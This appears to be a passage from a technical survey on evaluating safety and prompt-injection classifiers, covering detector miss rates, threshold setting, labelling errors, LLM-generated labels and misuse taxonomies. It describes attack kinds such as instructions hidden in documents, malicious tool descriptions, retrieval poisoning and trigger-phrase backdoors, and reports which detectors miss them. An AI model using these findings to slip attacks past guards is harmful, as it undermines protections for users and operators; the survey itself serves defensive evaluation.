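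| Detector | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Scams and misinformation hidden in documents | Hidden instructions that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI Guard v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| PromptGuard 2, smaller version | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |

The last column covers instructions such as translating the answer or replacing words with emoji. All three detectors did worst on these, perhaps because the instructions contain nothing harmful in themselves.

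Biswas also measured "severity", which is 1 minus the score, averaged over the missed attacks. It stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it, so the missed attacks scored close to zero even when the miss rate was fairly low.

Much of that result follows from the definition of a missed attack, which is one that scores below the threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, so severity couldn't have been lower than 0.972 for any detector. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases.

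An operator who sends only inputs with borderline scores, say from 0.3 to 0.7, to a human reviewer won't find these attacks. The scores could still be useful for ranking inputs, since 0.003 might be unusually high for a detector that gives most harmless inputs 0.0005.

#### Why the usual calibration error looks healthy

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often attacks occur, so that about 20% of the inputs it scores at 0.2 are attacks. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual attack rate. The larger PromptGuard 2 had an error of only 0.062 on scams and misinformation hidden in documents, which looks good.

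This is because the test set contained 778 harmless documents and 60 attacks. A detector that gave every input a score of zero would have a calibration error of 60/838, or about 0.07, but would catch no attacks.

Biswas proposes calculating the error on attacks alone, which gives 0.907 for the same scores. That figure reveals the problem but doesn't really measure calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated detector will give most attacks low scores when they are rare and hard to recognise. Recall at a stated false positive rate shows the danger more simply.

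#### Bad thresholds and bad rankings

A classifier can miss attacks because it can't tell them from harmless inputs or because its threshold is too high, and these problems need different fixes. Biswas also tested a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, which missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions that change the output. Its AUC on them was 0.909, meaning that it scored a random document containing one above a random harmless document about 91% of the time. The fixed threshold was too high for this kind of input, as the false positive rate of 0.1% also suggests, so lowering it would catch more attacks.

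ProtectAI Guard v2 had an AUC of 0.424 on the same inputs, which is worse than guessing. When Biswas reset its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on the documents themselves, it missed 99.3% of the attacks. The detector would need different training, because changing the threshold can't correct its tendency to score attacks lower than benign inputs.

To check whether the classifiers were missing attacks that work, Biswas ran the attacks hidden in documents against two small open models. Between 41% and 43% succeeded, and ProtectAI Guard v2 and the larger PromptGuard 2 had missed more than half of the successful attacks. All the attacks came from BIPIA, so the rates could differ for other documents.

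### A test that exposes these failures

Ordinary testing measures how well a classifier handles more examples like those in its training data. Developers can measure how well it handles other kinds of examples by changing which examples they leave out of training and how they set the threshold.

#### Remove duplicates across datasets

Removing duplicate prompts has to come first, because copies can undermine every later step. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset, and all of these prompts were benign. When one dataset is left out of training, the classifier will still have seen any of its prompts that have copies in the others.

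A classifier can also score well by memorizing text if the test set contains near-copies of its training prompts. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes how a company tested its own detector for this. The method compares the five-character sequences in each pair of prompts and groups prompts that share at least about 80% of them. Each group then goes entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. The difference between the scores with and without grouping shows how much of the result came from memorization.

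Their check for other leaks is less useful. They compared the detector's existing predictions with shuffled labels and got a result no better than chance. Shuffled labels would produce that result however much the test data had leaked. Retraining the detector on shuffled labels is a better check, because a score above chance would then suggest that the training set included test examples.

#### Hold out sources and categories

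Leaving each source out of training in turn, then testing on it, shows how well a classifier handles unfamiliar formatting and style. The developer should first merge sources with a common origin, as Fomin did with Gandalf and Mosscap. Otherwise, the held-out dataset may closely resemble one in the training data. The developer can also run a word-counting model on the same test. If it does nearly as well as the classifier, the test probably doesn't require much understanding of attacks.

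Leaving a whole category out of training shows what might happen when a new type of attack appears. The results can be very different from those of leaving out a single dataset. The recall of Fomin's probe on plainly harmful requests fell from 71% to 45% when both datasets of such requests were left out. But accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets of hidden instructions were left out as well, so more data on a type of attack doesn't always help a classifier recognise it in a new source.

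#### Hold out later months

Attackers and ordinary users both change what they write, so developers should also train on older data and test on newer data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

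Even the later figure may be too low, because the benign requests came from WildChat and the jailbreaks from other collections, so the detector could have told them apart partly by their source. That advantage was available throughout, so the increase is more informative than either rate. The evidence is also from 2023, and attacks may change at a different speed now.

#### Fix one threshold at a low false positive rate

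Developers should choose the threshold using benign requests that resemble live traffic and are outside the test set, then keep it for every source, category and month. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset would hide a problem for operators, who can't know in advance which dataset the next request will resemble. In Fomin's experiments, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another.

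*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector's false positive rate can depend heavily on which benign requests it is tested on. One detector tested, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored malicious and benign examples. With its threshold set to give a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions, MTK had a false positive rate of 11.6% to 27.2% on real users' messages from ToxicChat, depending on the model.

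MTK's average recall of 96.5% on Llama-2 depended on flagging almost a quarter of ordinary messages. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold using ToxicChat, the false positive rate returned to about 5%, but average recall fell to 57.0%. At a 1% false positive rate, none of the detectors that use a model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6% recall across twelve types of jailbreak, although the best average AUC was 0.962.

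The sample used to set the threshold also has to be large. With 200 benign prompts, as in the Dolly test, a 1% limit on false positives would depend on the two or three highest scores. Small changes in the threshold can also change recall sharply. For one type of jailbreak on Llama-2, MTK's recall jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Developers should therefore report recall at several nearby thresholds and for each type of attack. A single F1 score can hide these differences, and it can be high even for a classifier that flags every prompt, which would score 84.4% on Goehausen and Sousa's collection.

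After adding data to repair a weakness, developers need to rerun the whole test. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious examples with ones resembling a jailbreak it usually missed. On Llama-3, recall on that jailbreak rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall on the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on the targeted jailbreak from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

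## How labelling errors and disagreement limit accuracy

Holding out datasets and fixing a threshold won't reveal wrong labels. A test counts an error whenever the classifier and the label differ, even if the classifier is right. A classifier trained on wrong labels learns to repeat the mistakes. Developers need to know why labels are wrong, because hiring more labellers fixes some causes and makes others worse.

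### Why labellers disagree

Two people may label a prompt differently because one made a mistake, because the rule is unclear, or because they disagree about what is harmful even though both understand the rule and the prompt. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, argue that each cause needs its own remedy, and that majority voting, the usual practice, treats all three alike.

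| Cause | Example | More labellers | Better rules | More context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | A tired labeller marks a ransomware request safe | Helps, because the others outvote the mistake | Helps if the labeller misunderstood the task | Rarely helps |
| An unclear rule | The policy bans "offensive language", and a teacher asks for examples to discuss in class | Makes the labels consistent, perhaps consistently wrong | Helps | Helps only if the rule says that purpose matters |
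| Different views | One person finds a joke about body hair harmful and another doesn't | Shows how opinion divides | Helps only by choosing a side | Sometimes helps |

Suppose that each labeller makes independent slips on 5% of prompts. A majority of three will be wrong on only about 0.7%. Now suppose that a rule is unclear and 60% of labellers misread it in the same way. A majority of three will follow the wrong reading 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

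Oesterling and colleagues looked for these causes in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. They learned a simple set of rules that approximated each person's labels, then compared it with rules learned from experts' labels. Some people misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply, and marked safe replies unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, and the instructions didn't specify whether that was acceptable. Groups also differed in their judgements. College-educated annotators marked a suggestion of tea for a cough unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while those with a high school education or less marked it safe.

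*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that even board-certified psychiatrists couldn't reliably agree on whether a chatbot's replies were therapeutically appropriate, because they judged the replies from different professional frameworks. Adding more psychiatrists would not resolve the disagreement, so someone would have to decide which view the policy adopts.

Labels can also be correct for one purpose and wrong for another. The annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses, marked the *safer* response in each pair. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini checked 43,452 of these pairs and classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe. GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes too, but a developer who labelled every preferred response "safe" would almost certainly add thousands of wrong labels to the training data.

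More context helps labellers when it includes a relevant fact they were missing, such as what the user asked for earlier in the conversation. But when an attacker and a defender send the same text, the fact that distinguishes them often isn't recorded anywhere, in which case more context can't help.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The share of prompts on which two labellers agree can be misleading when harmful prompts are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

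kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Take two labellers who each mark 5 of 100 prompts harmful, but never the same ones. They disagree on 10 prompts and agree on the other 90, so observed agreement is 90%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would say "harmful" 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and "safe" 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and

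kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

The labellers agree 90% of the time and have not agreed on a single harmful prompt.

Kappa also depends on how common harmful prompts are, which makes it hard to compare between datasets. Suppose two labellers each judge 95% of harmful prompts and 95% of safe ones correctly, and make their errors independently. They will agree on 90.5% of prompts in any dataset. Their kappa will be 0.81 if half the prompts are harmful but about 0.14 if only 1% are, although the labellers are just as accurate. Developers should therefore report the share of harmful prompts alongside kappa, and how often, when one labeller marked a prompt harmful, the other did too.

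Clear questions can produce high agreement. For *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three annotators judged 3,000 model responses using guidelines the researchers had revised over several rounds. All three agreed on 92% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.83. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 on 100 responses, where three annotators decided only whether each response fully answered a malicious question. Both tasks are easier than deciding whether a borderline request is harmful. Labellers can also agree perfectly while applying a bad rule, so a high kappa doesn't show that the rule is right.

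### How a few wrong labels distort a score

Imagine a test set of 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and suppose that 2% of the labels in each class are wrong:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually harmful | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Actually safe | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

A perfect detector flags only the 100 prompts that are actually harmful. But the labellers marked 296 prompts as harmful, including just 98 of those 100, so the detector's measured recall is 33%. A detector that repeated all the labellers' mistakes would have a measured recall and precision of 100%, although two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

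Nearly all the damage comes from the 198 safe prompts labelled harmful. A reviewer can correct all of these errors by carefully rereading only the 296 prompts labelled harmful, about 3% of the dataset.

On a balanced benchmark, the same error rate mainly distorts recall measured at low false positive rates. If 5,000 of the 10,000 prompts are harmful, a perfect detector appears to have 98% recall. However, the 5,000 prompts labelled safe include 100 harmful ones. A developer who wants a false positive rate of 0.1% has to raise the threshold until the detector flags only 5 of those 5,000. If the 100 mislabelled prompts get the same range of scores as other harmful prompts, the detector will also miss about 95% of all harmful prompts at that threshold. The developer would conclude that a nearly perfect detector was useless at low false positive rates.

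#### Checking the benchmark against the classifier

Developers often find labelling errors when they read their classifier's failures. Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard model disagreed with benchmark labels (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026). The reviewers blamed the label in 51.5% of cases and the model in 45.6%, and left the rest unresolved. They judged 77% of the model's apparent misses to be safe prompts wrongly labelled harmful, including "Write a plan for world domination". Correcting these labels lowered the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

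The company calls its corrected figures conservative because it changed only the labels it judged wrong and had not reviewed every failure. But reviewing only failures can hardly lower a model's score, because nobody rereads a harmful prompt that the model and the benchmark both call safe. The reviewers also applied the same written rules that the company had used to generate its training data, so some of the labels they judged wrong may reflect a different policy rather than an error. For example, they judged a Spanish request about how to stalk someone's photos on Facebook to be safe because looking at public photos is legal, but another company might reasonably restrict it.

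Zaratiana and colleagues also found many doubtful labels when they inspected a sample of their guard model's errors. Benchmarks had labelled some prompts safe even though they asked about lethal methods or discussed covert poisoning. A fairer audit would also include cases where the model and the label agree, and would hide the model's prediction from the reviewers.

### The AIMS study of difficult prompts

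The study of written intents by Ferrao and colleagues records in more detail how people label difficult prompts. Its dataset, AIMS, comes from the training data of WildGuardMix, which people had not originally labelled. To find difficult prompts, the researchers trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English data, ran them on the rest, and selected prompts whose average harm score was between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were adversarial, meaning they were worded to get past a model's safeguards.

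Six university students labelled the prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote a sentence describing the user's goal and rated it "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". Ferrao and colleagues later reduced these ratings to safe or harmful. They kept 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

On 225 prompts with more than one annotation, kappa was 0.55, which is usually considered moderate agreement. Annotators could exclude prompts they found too ambiguous, which might have raised kappa.

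The new labels matched the original ones for 72.5% of the prompts. Annotators changed 15.2% from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Disguises seem to have caused some of the original errors, since annotators changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts.

Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that classifiers found difficult, where labels are more likely to be wrong or disputed, so their result doesn't mean that 27.5% of WildGuardMix's labels are wrong. Even for these prompts, much of the difference may be ordinary disagreement. If the annotators marked about half of these prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they agreed with each other about 78% of the time, only slightly more often than they agreed with the original labels.

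The new labels do seem better for training, though. In a controlled comparison using the same prompts, replacing the original labels raised average F1 from 80.0 to 81.1 out of 100. Adding the written intents raised it by about the same amount again, to 82.2.

#### What training on written intents gained

Ferrao and colleagues tried four ways of using the intents:

- **Supervised training:** the model learns to write the user's intent and then the label.
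- **Preference training:** the model learns to prefer the human annotation to faulty ones that it generated itself.
- **Distillation:** a larger model writes out reasoning that leads to the human label, and a smaller model learns to imitate it.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model writes several answers to each prompt and gets a higher reward for those with the correct label. In one version, the reward also depends on whether the intent matches the human one.

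The table shows F1 out of 100 on five benchmarks. The first five rows use Llama 3.1 8B and the last three use Gemma 3 12B.

| Model and training | WildGuardTest | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no added training | 76.2 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 51.6 | 76.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama, supervised | 85.6 | 90.8 | 80.3 | 66.4 | 72.8 | 79.2 |
| Llama, preference (best version) | 85.6 | 88.4 | 82.4 | 73.3 | 76.5 | 81.2 |
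| Llama, reward for label | 87.1 | 90.4 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama, reward for label and intent | 86.3 | 95.8 | 80.8 | 74.3 | 80.9 | 83.6 |
| Gemma, no added training | 85.3 | 90.2 | 82.0 | 64.4 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Gemma, supervised | 85.7 | 88.4 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 80.8 |
| Gemma, distillation with human intents | 87.6 | 93.6 | 80.5 | 70.2 | 79.2 | 82.2 |

The best version was trained on only about a thousand prompts and had a higher average score than any other system tested, including GPT-5.4, which averaged 81.5. Rewarding the intent as well as the label raised the average by 1.8 points. The gains were large on XSTest, which contains safe prompts that sound dangerous, and on ToxicChat, which contains real user messages, but scores fell on WildGuardTest and Aegis 2.0.

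The simplest comparison, which used supervised training on the same examples, favours written intents the most. Llama scored 75.0 on two validation sets when it learned to write the intent before the label, and 66.8 when it learned only the label.

The evidence for preference training is weaker. Ferrao and colleagues repeated it ten times with different faulty annotations and selected the best run using validation data. Over all ten runs, the two main methods averaged 79.5 and 78.6, while supervised training scored 79.2, so neither method clearly improved on it on average. For distillation, including an intent worked better than reasoning alone in 9 of 12 pairings of large and small models, and human-written intents worked best in 6 of the 12.

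Some of the benchmarks are also more independent of the training process than others. WildGuardTest comes from the same project as the training prompts, and the researchers used other portions of ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0 to choose between versions. XSTest and OpenAI Moderation are more independent, and the best version beat the untrained Llama by about 5 points on each.

#### The model that judged the intents

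Another model, Gemma 3 27B, judged whether a generated intent matched the human one. To check it, a domain expert and a second person independently rated 100 of the comparisons it had judged. The table shows how often each pair agreed:

| Pair | Accept or reject | Kappa | Good, decent or bad match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert | 74% | 0.48 | 64% | 0.43 |
| Judge and second person | 66% | 0.32 | 51% | 0.24 |
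| Expert and second person | 80% | 0.60 | 66% | 0.48 |

The expert disagreed with 28% of the judge's rejections. One form of preference training needed only the judge's decision to accept or reject. But reinforcement learning gave different rewards for good, decent and bad matches, so it relied on the distinctions that the judge made less reliably.

All 100 comparisons came from preference training. A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to write whatever the judge rewards, so the judge might be less reliable on that model's outputs. Gains on outside benchmarks suggest the reward was still useful, but they don't show that the stated intents are accurate.

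About 30% of the supervised model's errors remained under every later method the researchers used. Some of these errors involved prompts with disputable labels. For example, annotators had marked a request for "hot truth or dare tasks" for a party as safe, but every version of the model flagged it.

Reducing four choices to two also removes the annotators' doubts from the training labels. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a dataset that avoids this by keeping a "borderline" label. The Qwen Team's similar "controversial" label substantially improved its model's results on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

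### Agreement in Aegis 2.0

Unlike AIMS, Aegis 2.0 is a large general dataset. Twelve people worked on it, and at least three labelled each example. Ghosh and colleagues report about 74% agreement among the annotators but do not report a kappa.

The 74% can't be used to judge whether Aegis 2.0's labels are more or less consistent than those in AIMS, because the corresponding kappa depends on what was counted and how often annotators chose each label. If the figure refers to safe-or-unsafe decisions, kappa would be 0.48 if annotators marked half of the examples unsafe, but only 0.19 if they marked a fifth unsafe. If it counts matching choices among the many categories of harm, chance agreement would be lower and kappa higher.

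The annotators also gave each conversation a single label, so if a user asked for something harmful and the model refused, the whole conversation counted as unsafe, even though the refusal was safe. For conversations that people had marked unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on whether the response itself was harmful.

Removing only the models' labels from the method lowered F1 for judging responses from 75.3 to 51.1 on WildGuardTest and from 78.9 to 52.1 on XSTest. Adding more human labels for whole conversations would not have prevented this drop, because those labels don't apply to the response separately.

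The human labels have a similar weakness when developers use them for prompts. If a harmless question received a harmful answer, the question was also given the conversation's "unsafe" label. Ghosh and colleagues considered this appropriate for prompts that invite a harmful response, but it can mislabel an innocent question that the model answered badly.

### When models produce the labels

Models can label far more text than would be affordable with human labellers, but they tend to repeat the same mistakes. A classifier will usually still learn to flag an attack if 2% of the labels for it are wrong at random, but it will learn to let the attack through if a labelling model always labels it safe.

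#### Relabelling in Protect

Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) found in *Protect* that many labels on examples of toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection depended on keywords and ignored context. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel the examples. Gemini's label differed from the original on 10,079 of 48,218 texts (20.9%). Of these, 9,738 changed from violation to acceptable and 341 changed the other way.

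In AIMS, people changed labels in both directions at similar rates. Here, 97% of the changes go one way, probably because Gemini applied a more lenient rule than the original labellers. That rule may well be better if the old abuse labels really were based on single words. But if Gemini is too lenient about some kind of subtle abuse, thousands of examples will train the new classifier to allow it.

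The researchers checked only samples of the label changes. Their policy was to keep every original violation label on images, but their statistics list 2,104 images as changed from violation to acceptable. These may be changes that Gemini proposed and the researchers rejected. The researchers also converted the texts to speech and gave the audio the same labels, so any wrong text label appears twice.

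The relabelling also covered the test examples. A classifier trained and tested on Gemini's labels scores higher when it copies Gemini's mistakes, while a competitor scores lower for avoiding them. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of their comparison for this reason, but the same bias could favour their own classifier over the others. Testing the classifiers on labels from people who hadn't seen Gemini's answers would show how large the bias is.

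The 21% disagreement in Protect is between one model and old labels of uncertain quality, and the 74% agreement in Aegis 2.0 is between people, so neither figure measures accuracy.

#### How errors pass from model to model

Developers often use an existing guard model to label data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained activation probes to reproduce the verdicts of Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 missed most jailbreaks in Fomin's tests, and a probe that copied it perfectly would miss them too, while scoring 100% against the guard model's labels.

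Experiments on a different task show that a trained model's performance can closely match its labeller's. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, trained small models to find names of people, companies and other things in text. On four datasets, the small models' F1 scores were within about 3 points of those of the language model that had labelled their training data. When trained on correct labels, they scored 9 to 17 points higher. Training methods that ignored suspicious labels improved average scores by up to 2 points, recovering only a small part of the loss.

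Labelling errors may reduce accuracy most in rare categories. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that small text classifiers trained on labels written by language models became less accurate and less stable, especially on categories with few examples. Filtering the labels or combining several models only partly helped. This is a concern for misuse classifiers because serious harms are often rare in the data.

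A classifier doesn't have to reproduce all of its labeller's errors. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, overrode its "safe" labels on datasets known to contain only harmful prompts, and trained much smaller classifiers on the results. They tested the classifiers on 6,361 examples with independent labels, so the scores didn't depend on agreement with Llama Guard. One small classifier wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard. The small classifiers did about as well as Llama Guard on adversarial prompts, but worse on straightforward ones.

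#### Why several models aren't independent judges

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong on 10% of prompts, a majority vote will be wrong on 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still on 10% when they all fail on the same prompts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to share errors, especially accurate models and those from the same developer.

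The jury for Aegis 2.0 may have had this problem. Two of its three members, Mixtral 8x22B and Mistral NeMo, were made by Mistral, so they could outvote the third. Ghosh and colleagues couldn't use WildGuard, another guard model, directly for licensing reasons, so they chose a jury whose labels correlated well with WildGuard's. The new labels could therefore contain some of WildGuard's mistakes. Mo and colleagues relabelled nine datasets using three models from different companies, which makes shared errors less likely.

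#### Using a small human-checked sample

Developers can estimate a labelling model's errors by having people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers. With enough examples of each class, they can correct the estimated share of harmful prompts:

true share = (share labelled harmful − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the earlier test set, the labels mark 2.96% of prompts as harmful, with 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The formula gives (0.0296 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02), or 1%, which is the true share. But the result is sensitive to the sample. If the developer had estimated the false positive rate at 1.5%, the formula would have given about 1.5%, which is 50% too high.

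The formula corrects the total without showing which labels are wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a statistical model that also estimates each item's probability of belonging to a class, using repeated judgements from the same language model. In some conditions it needs no human labels, but its estimates can be wrong if its assumptions about the errors are wrong. For rare harms, a simple random sample will contain very few harmful prompts, so developers should also have people check a larger share of the prompts that the model flagged or scored near the threshold. They should then adjust their estimates for the uneven sampling.

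## How to build and validate a taxonomy

Careful labelling can't make up for badly defined categories, such as "fraud" and "cyber misuse" categories that both seem to cover a phishing email. Developers can borrow better categories from many existing taxonomies. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) cite a count of at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk, and say that almost all of them list risks without showing how to test for them. Their company, Eticas, sells such testing, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

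People often build taxonomies by intuition. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) reviewed 73 papers that proposed a taxonomy and judged that 24 had no explicit method. It proposed a method in which the makers fix a purpose and a stopping rule, draft some categories, try them on cases, and revise until they meet the rule. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that about two thirds of later taxonomies in information systems followed this method, but that only 56 of the 164 articles it analysed evaluated a taxonomy.

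A misuse taxonomy also needs written rules for borderline cases and a trial in which independent coders assign cases to its categories, because those categories will become training labels.

### Choosing a purpose and a unit

Nickerson and colleagues start with a meta-characteristic, a broad property from which every category must follow. In their example, a taxonomy of computers for buyers who care about speed should be based on processing power, such as memory and processor type, while one for buyers who care about what they can do with the machine should be based on how people interact with it. Both taxonomies can be correct for the same computers.

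A team deciding which requests to block needs categories based on what the model's answer would let someone do. To find out why its classifier misses attacks, a team needs categories based on what the classifier can observe, like the defender-centred groups in intrusion detection. Putting both kinds of category in one list would create overlaps, since a request for ransomware can also be hidden in a story.

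Nickerson and colleagues avoid this by defining a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, in each of which every case has exactly one value. A phishing email could at the same time have "fraud" as its harm, "open request" as its form and "first contact with the victim" as its stage.

The makers also have to decide whether one case is a message, a conversation, an account or a whole operation. No single message revealed the deception in the dating apps with AI personas, so a category for deceptive companion apps would be useless to someone labelling messages but reasonable for someone labelling operations.

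*Agents of Chaos*, a review of sources up to July 2026, has unusually clear rules for what counts as a separate attack. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) collected 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and divided them into 284 "atomic attacks". They counted attacks separately if the attacks used different mechanisms, targeted materially different parts of the system, or differed in another way that made them different processes, such as in the attacker's access or what triggers the attack. They did not separate attacks that differed only in wording, the model attacked or the resulting harm.

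Under these rules, malicious instructions in a web page and in an email can count as the same attack, because both exploit an agent's failure to separate instructions from data. Two attacks delivered in the same file count as different if one relies on the agent obeying a sentence and the other on the computer running a program. Counting every payload would give a much larger total from the same sources, so the number of attacks in a category means little without the counting rule.

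### Drafting from theory and from cases

People building a taxonomy can start with ideas about how cases differ and then look for examples, or start with examples and look for what they have in common. Nickerson and colleagues recommend starting with ideas when the builders know the subject well but have little data, and with examples when they have a lot of data but don't know the subject well. The builders can switch between the two approaches in later rounds.

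They demonstrated this with mobile phone applications. They first drew two dimensions from voice calls, messaging and mobile television: whether the user interacts in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. They then added five more applications, including navigation and advertising, to test whether those dimensions were enough.

The same alternation works for misuse. A team building a fraud taxonomy could start with the steps any scam requires, such as finding victims, gaining their trust, taking their money and hiding it, and then read records of real scams. The network in Cambodia that OpenAI described also used ChatGPT to track employees' debts, which fits none of those four steps. The team would have to decide whether running the business behind a scam belongs in the taxonomy.

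In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues drafted categories from earlier research, then revised them while reading 191 cases of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024, mostly drawn from news and social media. They separated similar tactics by whether the output showed a real person, whether it was static or interacted in real time, and how people used it. For example, a fake recording of a politician that acts in the politician's name counted as impersonation, while a fake photograph of a celebrity in a country they had never visited counted as "appropriated likeness".

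Nonconsensual sexual images and sexual images of children could each fit several of these tactics. Marchal and colleagues gave each its own category because the harm is severe and because companies generally forbid such images however people use them. That choice follows from the taxonomy's purpose, since trust and safety teams have to handle these cases differently.

Experts can also suggest what a taxonomy should include. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) developed a taxonomy of AI security incidents. They held twelve calls with specialists to ask what they would want in an incident report, and compared the answers with existing databases and research. The resulting taxonomy resembles a form, with fields such as the model, its suppliers, the attacker's intent and the harm. It covers attacks on AI systems, not the use of AI to attack others,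 so a misuse team could copy the procedure but would need different categories.

### Writing rules for borderline cases

A definition usually settles the easy cases. For the hard ones, coders need a rule that names the competing categories and says how to choose between them. Truong-Le and colleagues sorted attacks on agents into eight classes and gave each attack one primary class, based on the mechanism that was decisive. The table shows three of their examples:

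| Attack | Tempting class | Primary class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the description of a tool that the agent can use | Prompt injection | Attack on tools | The attack works by manipulating how the tool presents itself |
| Planted text in a document collection that the agent searches | Prompt injection | Poisoning of memory or retrieval | The attack can't work without the stored text |
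| Training that makes a model misuse a tool when a certain phrase appears | Attack on tools | Backdoor | Someone implanted the behaviour earlier, and the phrase activates it |

When an incident has several parts, the coder first decides whether it was one attack or several. A single attack can have several stages or cause several harms. The coder then gives each attack a primary class and records other properties, such as its goal and the harm it caused, in separate fields.

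In the earlier example, a calendar appointment's description contained an instruction to give a stranger access to a smart lock, and annotators gave it three labels. Under these rules, it would probably be one attack, with prompt injection as its primary class and the break-in risk recorded in the harm field. Training a classifier only on the primary class would leave out the break-in risk, so the training data should keep all the fields.

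The most useful rules in a misuse taxonomy come with two examples, one just inside the category and one just outside. For fraud, the example inside could be "Write an email from our payroll department asking staff to confirm their bank details", and the one outside could be "Explain why staff fall for fake payroll emails". The rule also has to cover a user who asks for the payroll email but claims to be running a phishing test. If the policy doesn't settle that case, coders need an "undecided" label, because otherwise each of them will decide it on their own.

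### Coding cases independently

Coders should classify the same cases separately before they discuss them. Two members of Marchal's team read every report independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Discussion can correct mistakes, but the final labels don't show which definitions caused the disagreements, so it helps to keep each coder's original labels too.

Bieringer and colleagues used pilots to revise and test their taxonomy. Two of them coded 16 incidents with an early version, then changed its questions, sections and explanations. Three of them tagged five incidents with the revised version. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that coders share by the number of different tags they used. If two coders apply ten tags each and share eight, they have used twelve different tags, and the index is 8/12, or 0.67.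 Agreement on the five incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71.

The disagreements are more informative than the mean. The largest concerned the type of harm, and two of the three coders had much less background in that subject than the third. Training or better guidelines might fix that. The coders also disagreed about whether an incident could happen to other AI systems. Since no standard way of assessing this exists, the makers would have to invent one or accept unreliable answers. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, so Bieringer and colleagues advised using it only to support people. (They ran that test in about early 2025, and current models may do better.)

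#### Agreement about what counts as a case

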